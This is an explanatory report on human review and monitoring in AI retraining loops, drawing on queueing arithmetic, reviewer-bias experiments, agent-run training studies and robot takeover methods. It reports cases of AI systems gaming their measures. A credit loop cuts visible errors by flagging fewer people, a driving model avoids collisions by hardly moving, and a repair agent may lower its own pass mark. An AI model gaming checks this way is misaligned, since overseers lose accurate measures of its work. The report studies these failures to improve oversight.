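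Review also takes time, which the model counts as part of τ, the delay before one improvement starts to help with the next. However much research the system does, the rate of improvement cannot grow faster than (ln R)/τ. With an R of 1.5 and a τ of six months, doubling takes at least ten months. If human work accounts for a fifth of τ, speeding up everything else can raise this limit at most fivefold, as in the warehouse.

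Burtsev's argument is about mechanisms, and he presents his numbers as illustrations rather than estimates. In his simulations χ simply rises as the AI becomes more capable, so they do not show what an overloaded review team would do. The model also has no term for the harm done by a faulty successor, so it can represent how much review slows development but not most of the reasons for reviewing. It applies only loosely to the warehouse, because getting better at reading postcodes does not make a system better at retraining itself.

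### Four ways to loosen the ceiling

A company can get more than a fivefold speedup by changing the human work. If the warehouse removed the 2 days of human work and sped up the rest tenfold, a round would take 0.8 days, making it 12.5 times as fast as the original. Several options are less drastic, but each gives up some safety.

**Batching** means approving several repairs together. If the same 2 days of human work cover ten repairs, each needs only 0.2 days. But parcels keep going astray while the earliest failures wait for the batch to fill. Faults are also harder to trace. If each repair has an independent 5% chance of causing a regression, a batch of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer then has to find the bad repair or hold back the nine good ones with it, and she will be under pressure to let the whole batch through.

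**Triage** means sorting cases by risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leaving novel, irreversible or high-impact ones to people. If the warehouse only changes the order of the queue, the added delay for other cases can be small. For the team with 24 arrivals and a capacity of 25, putting 4 of the 24 first cuts their time from 1 day to about 0.09 and raises the others' to 1.18. If 12 of the 24 count as urgent, the rest take almost 1.9 days. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), a queueing study of radiology, warns that evaluating only the prioritised patients can miss the delays to everybody else. Those delays also affect serious cases that the software has wrongly sorted as routine.

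Triage that skips review entirely saves more time, but Lykouris and Weng point out that unreviewed cases give a retraining model no correct answers to learn from, so its mistakes about what is safe can persist. Their method reserves some reviews for cases whose answers would improve later decisions, with no more than one such case waiting at a time.

**Adding reviewers** raises throughput, and sharing one queue helps further. If two sorters can each handle 25 cases a day and each has a separate queue receiving 24, a case takes a day to resolve, but with a common queue it takes about half a day. Robot fleets that share supervisors rely on the same effect. A second reviewer shortens an individual round only if the two can divide the work, and then neither sees all of it. If they look at different couriers, each may dismiss as a one-off what one person would have recognised as a pattern. Hiring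 may also fail to keep up with the load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, argues that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. If the warehouse starts with one sorter and 20 cases a day, and each year it hires another sorter while the cases double, then after two years 80 cases arrive each day and three sorters can handle 75.

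With **checking after release**, the new model goes live without waiting for the reviewer, who examines it over the next 2 days. If the warehouse handles 10,000 parcels a day and the new model misreads an extra 1%, 200 more parcels will be misrouted before the review ends. Trying the model on 5% of the traffic reduces this to 10, but a courier with one parcel in a thousand would then contribute about one parcel to the trial, and a regression affecting only that courier would probably go unnoticed. The reviewer also needs the authority to restore the old model, and the harm must be reversible, so this method is suitable for birthday presents but not for urgent medicines.

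For ordinary parcels, a small trial with a check afterwards seems the best trade-off of the four. Medicines still need the check at the release gate, so the warehouse has to accept the ceiling for them.

Whichever of these the warehouse chooses, it needs to notice when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and recording how old the waiting cases are, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. A software company could take some of these figures from its code-review records. Above the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. The team that can handle 13 hard cases a day should receive at most 8 a day if it is to settle them in 0.2 days on average, so the loop that sends it 12 is running too fast.

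## Experiments on people who check automated systems

The calculations above assumed that the reviewer's error rates are fixed, for example that she wrongly rejects 5% of real failures. Experiments suggest that these rates will change with how often she encounters a real failure and whether she has already seen the machine's answer. Most of the evidence comes from people who search scans and photographs, and very little from engineers.

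### Rare failures

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools hidden among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, much as a screener looks for weapons in luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening, reports that cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

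The effect also appears in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's regular screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate test. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of them in the test, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. People miss even more targets when they are rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

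When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they get worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and their results suggest the second explanation. People shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not measurably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

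Suppose the warehouse reviewer becomes stricter in the same way and rejects 98% of false alerts instead of 90%. If she is no better at telling real alerts from false ones, the standard model of such decisions implies that she will also reject 19% of real alerts instead of 5%. At the prices used earlier, this is enough to make confirmation a slight loss.

Her shift should be smaller than in most of these experiments, because 27% of her alerts are real, whereas targets appeared in 2–5% of images in the typical study. Although only 2% of label types fail in a week, she sees just the ones the monitor has picked out. The release gate is harder, because if one retrained model in fifty has a serious regression, the person who approves releases is looking for something about as rare as the targets in the laboratory.

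*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. The cause of the rise seen in other studies is also in some dispute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter shifts may help more than urging reviewers to be less strict.

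### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security faults in software, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a warehouse reviewer confirms a false alert because the monitor raised it. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag, such as when an engineer approves a faulty model because every test passed.

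Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A more recent trial, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, fits that conclusion. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could use ChatGPT if they wanted. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones.

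*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured one of the largest effects. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers used no real AI and chose the wrong suggestions themselves, so the results show how much readers trusted advice they believed came from a machine rather than the performance of any product.

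Other experiments have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a mistake after seeing good advice in 29. The first rate would be higher if it counted only the assessments in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the United States Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

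In both these experiments, people gave an answer before they saw the machine's. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion from the start, which may account for some of the difference.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to confirming a model's errors. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored the last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong, so a worker who called every figure wrong would have scored 57%. Average accuracy was about 67%.

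How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They spotted 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule about which emissions count. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the accounting rules, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. In the warehouse, a reviewer is likely to notice a wrong digit but much less likely to notice a correctly read postcode that the courier's rules say the belt should ignore.

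Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These workers flagged fewer errors, as people do when disagreement means extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between the workers. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

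### When a person improves on the machine

An imperfect reviewer can still improve the whole system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out when this happens. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

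The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people judged fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

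More than 95% of the systems in the analysis had a person make the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how trigger confirmation usually works. Hardly any assigned people and software fixed parts of the task according to which was better at each. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. They did better when they handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways that may explain this. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

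This is a reason not to give one person in a retraining loop a veto over every alert. The warehouse should find out which kinds of alert she judges more accurately than the monitor does and ask her only about those. She might have an advantage with a courier's new layout, which she recognises from the announcement, but she may have none with blurred digits.

### Two engineers and four agents

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) comes closest to a test on actual model training. In its tasks, someone receives a customer's request, retrains an existing language model on the customer's data and prepares the result for use, within a budget and subject to human approval. The models are retrained for jobs such as recognising what a bank's customers are asking for, answering questions about company accounts and finding clauses in contracts.

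The title refers to a failure in which training appears to go well but the finished model is no better than the original. Ding and Zhan first produced this failure deliberately. Correct training raised one model's accuracy on the banking task from 33% to 78%. Accuracy reached only 34% when many labels in the data were wrong, and fell to 4% when labels were systematically swapped. Training error still fell, and the usual warning signs did not appear. An automatic detector that monitored training caught 11 of 12 severe cases and none of the 11 subtle ones, while a final test on examples the model had never seen caught all of them.

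Four AI agents then did the work alone, and two engineers did it with an AI coding assistant. An automatic scorer checked, among other things, whether they had understood the request and chosen a suitable training method.

| Who did the work | Errors of judgment | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A with assistant | 7 of 120 | 0.06 |
| Engineer B with assistant | 11 of 120 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4 of 40 | 0.10 |
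| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 of 40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 16 of 40 | 0.40 |

The engineers' rates are lower than the agents', but Ding and Zhan scored the engineers on an earlier set of six jobs with five kinds of judgment and the agents on a later set of four jobs with four kinds. Even without adjusting for this difference, Engineer B and the best agent have nearly the same rate. The scorer also marked everyone against answers written by one person.

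The agents' errors were less harmful than the rates suggest. In 32 of their 42 errors, the agents described the type of task, the measure of success or the data format differently from the answer key. All 38 models they delivered on these jobs still met the customer's accuracy target, and none was a silent failure. The delivery checks rejected 31 of them anyway, because of faults in the accompanying documents, cost reports or registration.

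The comparison cannot show how much the engineers contributed, because they all used the assistant and none of them reviewed the agents' work. On a deliberately vague request, the engineers also delivered a silent failure in one of five attempts, while older, cheaper agents did so in between two and five of five. An independent test before release seems to protect against silent failures better than either engineers or agents do, provided its examples represent what the customer needs.

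### Losing practice

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, about factories and aircraft, explains why a skilled reviewer may lose that skill. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to the operator. Operators used to learn how the process behaves by running it every day. Once a machine runs it, they get less practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened and skill matters most. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on their experience of running the process by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

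A retraining loop creates these conditions when it leaves the sorters only the hard cases, and a sorter hired next year may never read an ordinary label.

Researchers have measured some skill loss, mostly outside machine learning. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign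 doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres may account for part of the drop.

The pilots' results are more worrying for engineers, whose work is almost all mental. The obvious precaution is to send reviewers some routine cases the model could handle, but this takes review time away from the hard cases.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Planting known cases is a good way to measure a reviewer's performance, but it is doubtful that it improves it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not raise detection above what double screening achieved. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets, including having people respond more slowly or search with a partner. The only one that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts of frequent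 targets and telling people after each trial whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms.

Feedback after every case can do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" when they learned the correct answer after each case, presumably because most of the answers confirmed that nothing was there. A warehouse that tells its reviewer about each false alert as soon as she rejects it may therefore make her more likely to reject the next one. The evidence on summaries at the end of a batch comes from a single publication, which found no such effect.

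A second reader is likely to help more if the two people work separately. The partners in Wolfe's experiment searched together and did no better than one person. If two warehouse reviewers each reject 19% of real failures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both reject the same real failure less than 4% of the time.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found that hiding the machine's verdict until the person has answered also reduces over-reliance. This is practical when the reviewer has to judge a single photograph, but less so when she needs the alert to know which of several thousand photographs to open. In that case, the warehouse could show her the photographs but hide the suspected cause.

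Another approach is to show a second opinion alongside the system's verdict. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can only help when the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

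Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, but can increase it when they don't. A link to the courier's delivery record should therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the monitor flagged the case. Financial rewards have also had mixed results. Beck and colleagues' bonus for general accuracy had no effect, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards.

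### From radiologists to engineers

None of these experiments asked engineers to decide whether a monitor's alert was real. A radiologist in a reading study has to answer from the image, whereas an engineer can rerun the model, ask the courier or wait a day for delivery records. The findings on visual search should therefore apply best to quick checks, such as opening fifty photographs, and least to an investigation that takes a morning. Beck and colleagues' result on rules probably carries over better, because more time with the tables would not have taught the workers accounting. Attributing a failure to its cause requires the same sort of knowledge, and an engineer who doesn't know how the belt software assigns bays may blame the model for the software's mistakes.

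The setting also affects which way people err. When the warehouse reviewer checks an alert from the monitor, the alert is usually false. Experience will push her to dismiss it and automation bias will push her to accept it, and no experiment shows which is stronger. At the release gate, the new model has passed its tests and is usually fine, so the rarity of bad models and automation bias both push her to approve it. If the warehouse can afford only one independent second reader, that person should work at the gate and read the new model's answers before seeing the test results.

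## Experiments on loops that check failures before they train

Four studies from 2026 run whole loops, or simulations of them, that include a check on failures, rather than testing reviewers alone. In all four, software does most of the checking, and people supply verdicts, rules or approvals.

### Deciding which failures are real and which training can repair

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs small language models after deployment. A larger language model runs the repair loop, starting from a log of the small model's answers, each with a pass or fail verdict and a corrected answer. The verdict comes from a fixed scoring rule, another language model acting as judge, or a person. A person's verdict replaces an automatic one.

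The agent groups the failures by pattern and labels each group fixable or external, which is a form of attribution. Training can't repair external failures, such as those caused by a badly written prompt, a mismatch in the data format or an ambiguous request.

Before training on a fixable group, the agent probes the live model to see whether the weakness is systematic. If the model seems to confuse two categories, the agent writes new inputs that lie on the border between them. If it seems to fail on long inputs, the agent lengthens inputs it handled correctly until one fails. The warehouse's mock labels could serve the same purpose. A probe filters out one-off errors, but it protects less against a wrong verdict, because if the judge has misunderstood a category, the agent that writes the probes may well misunderstand it too.

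*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often this kind of automatic attribution is right, because experts diagnosed the same cases. The paper's system answers questions from users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers by retrieving passages from the documentation and giving them to a language model. The loop repairs the documentation, the instructions and the search rather than the model's weights.

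For each answer, software checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information and, if not, whether the missing information was anywhere in the documentation. If it was, the search failed; otherwise, somebody needs to write a page. In one set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the documentation, so writing new pages for them would have been the wrong fix. Other checks look for faults in the tools, the instructions and the model.

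An ordered list of 28 rules makes the diagnosis. At first it agreed with the experts on 108 of 150 answers (72%). The team used the experts' written explanations of their corrections to propose twelve changes, and accepted three. Agreement rose to 123 of 150 (82%). On the 52 answers that the team had kept out of the design work, it rose from 35 to 40, so the final version still disagreed with the experts on nearly a quarter of them. The gain is also uncertain, because a rewording that should have made no difference changed 9 to 11 of 171 diagnoses, and about two-thirds of the reference diagnoses came from a single expert.

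A second language model audits the rules and can search the documentation itself. Jiang and colleagues let it overrule the rules only for seven kinds of decision, where it can check the evidence. In an earlier comparison on 45 held-out answers, this policy agreed with the experts 71% of the time, the same as always letting the second model overrule the rules. Agreement was 67% when the model could overrule the rules only if it reported high confidence, and 64% with the rules alone. These differences are small, but the model's confidence was often highest when it already agreed with the rules, which makes confidence a poor basis for handing over a decision.

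### Training on every failure

To measure how much their checks help, Atreja and colleagues compared the agent with a loop that retrains on everything. They simulated three batches of user traffic for each of seven tasks and made 15%, 25% and then 40% of the entries poisonous, so that training on them would teach the wrong behaviour. In one maths problem, for example, they changed "bought" to "didn't buy" but kept the recorded answer, which assumed the purchase. The agent is supposed to leave this problem out of training but keep one that only contains a typing error.

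After the third batch, one model scored 81.2% on the maths task when it trained on the agent's selection and 64.7% when it trained on everything. The largest gap was 43 points, on trivia questions. But the comparison favours the agent, because the loop that trained on everything received wrong corrections for about half of the poisonous entries and used the model's own uncorrected answers for about 30% of the noisy failures. Only the agent could return to an earlier model, so its score could only rise or stay level. On the trivia questions, 39.5 of the 43 points had appeared before the first poisonous batch arrived.

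A fairer test on the maths task gave every entry a correct answer, so that only the choice of training data differed.

| Training data | Accuracy on 572 test questions |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6% |
| Everything, 40% of it poisonous | 64.4% |
| Failures plus random clean examples | 68.5% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% |
| The agent's selection | 72.2% |

Training on only clean examples scored about seven points higher than training on everything. The agent's more elaborate selection added one more point, or about six questions. It did better than clean examples alone on ordinary questions (86.2% against 82.5%) and slightly worse on noisy ones. So most of the benefit came from keeping bad examples out, which a person who recognised them could also do. Even careless retraining beat no retraining here, though all the answers were correct.

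One repair of a model that sorts customer requests took an hour and cost an estimated $3.48. Atreja and colleagues assume an engineer costs $150 an hour, so the same money would buy less than a minute and a half of her time. By the confirmation rule given earlier, it isn't worth paying her to confirm failures just to prevent rounds this cheap. Her pay would be justified only if she stopped the loop from learning wrong answers.

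### A gate that tests more than the reported failures

A check at the end of the round can also catch a bad repair. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, the credit-checking study, simulates a queue of 23,000 alerts about company owners whose names match a watch list or a news report. The software should flag an owner if the match is of a relevant type and the owner's stake is at least 25%. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rule, and the old software starts to flag too many people.

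In the hardest version, the 25% threshold changes to apply to the effective stake. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 24% and should no longer be flagged. The loop looks for an edit to the checking program that restores correct decisions. The simulation uses a random search, not a language model, to pick edits from a fixed list that includes the right one.

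Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they see the false alarms but hardly any of the misses. A loop that only reduces visible errors can therefore succeed by flagging fewer people. Without the gate, the loop adopted 550 edits, and 309 of them increased the true number of errors on past cases. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the people it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs, it missed 79.7% on average, while its false alarm rate was as low as that of perfectly updated software.

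The gate tests each edit on past cases with known answers and imposes two conditions:

- (b − c)/n must be greater than zero by more than its statistical margin of error, where n is the number of cases in which the targeted kind of error is possible, b the number the edit puts right, and c the number it newly gets wrong;
- no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current software gets right may become wrong.

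The rejected edit described earlier told the software to ignore official designations. It easily met the first condition, with a gain of (287 − 4)/4,561, or 6.2 percentage points. It failed the second, which allowed only 33 regressions, because it would have caused 864. The gate then rejected 20 more small edits and four larger ones before the loop proposed a check on the effective stake at the right threshold. This check reduced false alarms by 26.3 points with only 21 regressions, and the gate accepted it.

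Across all 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate half of the past cases. This is a weak test, because both halves came from the same simulated stream.

The gate also depends on people, because past cases need answers under the new rule. When the gate used the old answers, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct repair 470 times. Someone in the compliance department has to write the new interpretation as a program that relabels the past cases, and the gate will enforce any mistakes in that program.

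### The automatic loop against an engineer

The credit study also compares the loop with an engineer who repairs the software by hand. It measures both by excess errors, the number of errors beyond those made by software that had the correct rule from the start. The last column below roughly estimates how quickly the engineer would have to deliver the repair to match the loop, assuming that errors build up at an even rate until the repair arrives.

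| Change in the rule | Automatic loop | Engineer after 2,000 cases | Delay at which they would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold, medium severity | 82 | 295 | about 560 cases |
| Fewer relevant types of match, medium severity | 236 | 455 | about 1,040 cases |
| Effective stake, medium severity | 228 | 293 | about 1,560 cases |
| Effective stake, high severity | 500 | 408 | about 2,450 cases |

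In the simulation, the engineer's repair arrives after 2,000 cases and is always correct. At a company that screens 200 people a day, that delay would be ten days. An engineer there who needed only two days would beat the loop in all four settings, and one who needed three weeks would lose in all four. The delay is not based on timings of real engineers, who might also get the repair wrong the first time.

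In the severe setting, the gate caused the loop's poor result. The simulation adds random errors to 2% of decisions, and a large change, even a correct one, exposes enough cases to those errors to exceed the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and the loop failed to recover in five of ten runs. With a 1% limit, the loop recovered in all ten runs and accepted no harmful changes. An engineer who saw the same repair fail narrowly and repeatedly would have had good reason to question the limit. The design provides for referring such cases to people, but the simulation doesn't include this step.

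### Human work before the first round

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put almost all of the human work before the loop starts. Their models plan a car's path from camera images. They chose to repair failures in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle between 1.1 and 2 seconds before the car would reach her. Companies with large fleets can collect such events on the road, but this team created them by inserting pedestrians and parked vehicles into computer reconstructions of 140 real street scenes.

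The researchers also wrote a program to demonstrate the right response, chose how to measure good driving, and set limits for accepting a retrained model. For example, the model could brake unnecessarily in at most 10% of the relevant tests, and its error on ordinary driving could grow by at most 10%.

After that, the rounds ran without anyone confirming failures, because the software had the pedestrian's position at every moment and could count any planned path that hit her as a failure. Each round created more training scenes at the levels of difficulty where the model failed most. The formula divides new scenes in proportion to the failure rates, treating any rate below 5% as 5%. If the model failed in 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the scenes at four levels, the next 400 scenes would be split 192, 128, 64 and 16.

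On separate test scenes, the collision-free rate (the share of critical moments at which the planned path avoided the pedestrian) rose over five rounds from 0.261 to 0.579 for the model AutoVLA and from 0.390 to 0.765 for another model, ReCogDrive. Rechecking the failures helped somewhat. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 0.751 when the latest failure rates guided each round, 0.723 when the first round's rates were used throughout, and about 0.69 when failure rates weren't used.

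The most useful preparation was a set of control scenes with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When the team left these out of ReCogDrive's training, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. In the control scenes, it planned to cover only 22% of the distance that the demonstration program covered, down from 67%.

The limit on unnecessary braking probably wouldn't have stopped this model, because its unnecessary braking rate was 5%. The team measured progress in the control scenes but set no limit on it. The training examples prevented the fault and the progress measure exposed it. Both existed because someone had anticipated that a car could avoid collisions by hardly moving. Similarly, the credit loop cut false alarms by no longer flagging people.

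Careful preparation can therefore replace human confirmation of each failure when people can specify the correct response and software can measure it. But it covers only the kind of failure people prepared for. To teach the models to stop at stop signs, Luo and colleagues had to write new scenes, demonstrations and measures. Models that had already learned about pedestrians also improved more slowly. After four rounds, AutoVLA stopped correctly 60% of the time if it had already learned about pedestrians, compared with 90% if it started from the original model.

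### What the loops left unrepaired

After the fifth round, AutoVLA still planned a collision at 42% of the critical moments and ReCogDrive at 23.5%. AutoVLA's last round improved its collision-free rate by only 0.001. Both models had learned to slow down before reaching a parked vehicle, but they remained poor at braking once a pedestrian appeared. The share of tests in which they braked noticeably harder rose from 9% to 11.5% for AutoVLA and from 4.5% to 18.5% for ReCogDrive. The rule for accepting a model did not include this measure, and the loop had no step for referring a persistent weakness to a person.

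The test also missed a failure because it evaluated planned paths from fixed positions. In closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions change the scene, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of episodes before the five rounds and 75% after them. Two further rounds of training in that simulation reduced the rate to 12%.

On a test track with a dummy pedestrian, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials before retraining, four of five after the main rounds, and two of five after the extra simulated training, even though the last version did best in simulation. Five trials per version are too few to rank them, but this was the only test in which a person judged the danger, since a trial failed if the safety driver had to brake.

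Pioneer Agent retrained a model that sorts customer requests and had failed on 453 of 2,999 of them. One round of retraining repaired 450 of the failures and caused one regression among 198 previously correct cases. In one of the remaining three failures, the test had mislabelled a question about the weather as one about a replacement bank card. Another request was phrased unusually, and the last fell between two categories. When the agent added 17 examples to fix these two real errors, the repair rate fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the earlier model. A person could have corrected the label and redrawn the boundary between the categories.

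Atreja and colleagues present this result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the share of all requests that the model originally handled correctly, and the second is the share of the model's earlier failures that the agent repaired. The training data included corrected versions of those failures, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new requests. The agent may also lower its own pass mark of 96% if it concludes that training can't fix the remaining failures, which means that software, rather than a person, decides to accept them.

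In *AskALCF*, software could not assign a diagnosis to 309 of 2,174 answers (14%), down from 900 before the experts' corrections. The documentation's owners must approve every change to it, and no approved change has yet reached the deployed system. Jiang and colleagues don't report how long proposals have waited, so the reason could be slow approval or that the project is still new.

The offline tests give some reason to keep the approval step. With new instructions, one language model asked 101 clarifying questions across 288 requests, down from 128, but it failed to ask a necessary question 9 times, up from 4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which an expert is better able to judge.

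### Whether any study isolates a human check

None of the four studies isolates the effect of a human check. The main experiments on Pioneer Agent don't compare the system with and without human verdicts. The credit simulation treats the engineer as a fixed delay and omits human approval before release. In the driving study, no one reviews anything between rounds.

*AskALCF* comes closest, because the experts' explanations led to changes that improved the diagnosis. But the team did not try to improve any version of the system without their help, and it measured the improvement against answers the experts also supplied.

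The studies do isolate several automatic checks. The evidence is strongest for the credit gate, because the same loop ran with and without it, although only in simulation. To test human review in a similar way, researchers could send the same suspected failures through two copies of a loop and let a reviewer reject cases before training in only one of them. Pioneer Agent's simulated logs would suit this well because the researchers know which entries are poisonous, so they could count how many of these the reviewer lets through and how many real failures she rejects.

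## Experiments in which people take over from robots

Robot experiments can measure the effect of a person stepping in, which the loops in the last section left out. A person who takes control of a failing robot may save the task, and her actions also show the model what it should have done. Researchers can count these takeovers and see whether the number falls in the next round.

### From demonstrations to takeovers

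The simplest way to teach a robot a task is to record a person doing it and train a model to copy them. The model makes small mistakes, which lead the robot into situations the person never encountered. For example, if the person always threads a ring onto a peg cleanly, the recordings don't show how to free a ring that has caught on the tip.

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot acts, an expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches, and the software adds these answers to the earlier data and trains again. According to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), the accumulated error with plain copying can in theory grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error, while with DAgger it grows only in proportion to the length.

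An expert often can't tell what the right action is without trying it. In HG-DAgger (2019), where HG stands for human-gated, the person therefore watches the robot and takes control when she sees trouble. A round then goes as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task.
2. A person, or in later versions a monitor, notices trouble.
3. The person takes control and steers the robot out of it.
4. The software stores each situation she met and what she did.
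5. The model trains on the old and new examples together, and the next round begins.

### Who decides on the takeover

Watching a robot all the time takes a lot of a person's time, so other methods let the robot request help. SafeDAgger does so when it predicts that the robot's next action would differ a lot from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but leaves the person in control for longer. Both can request help needlessly while the gripper moves through empty space, where a large difference hardly matters, and can fail to request it when a small difference would ruin a grasp.

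Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person during one attempt as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I the number of actions she performs each time.

One robot asks a person for help when versions of its model trained on different samples of the data produce conflicting actions, or when a separate model estimates a low chance of reaching the goal. The person sets a limit on these requests, such as 1% of all steps, and the software calculates the thresholds from the robot's record. The person can hand control back only when the robot would do nearly what they are doing and its estimated risk is below its usual level. This prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly.

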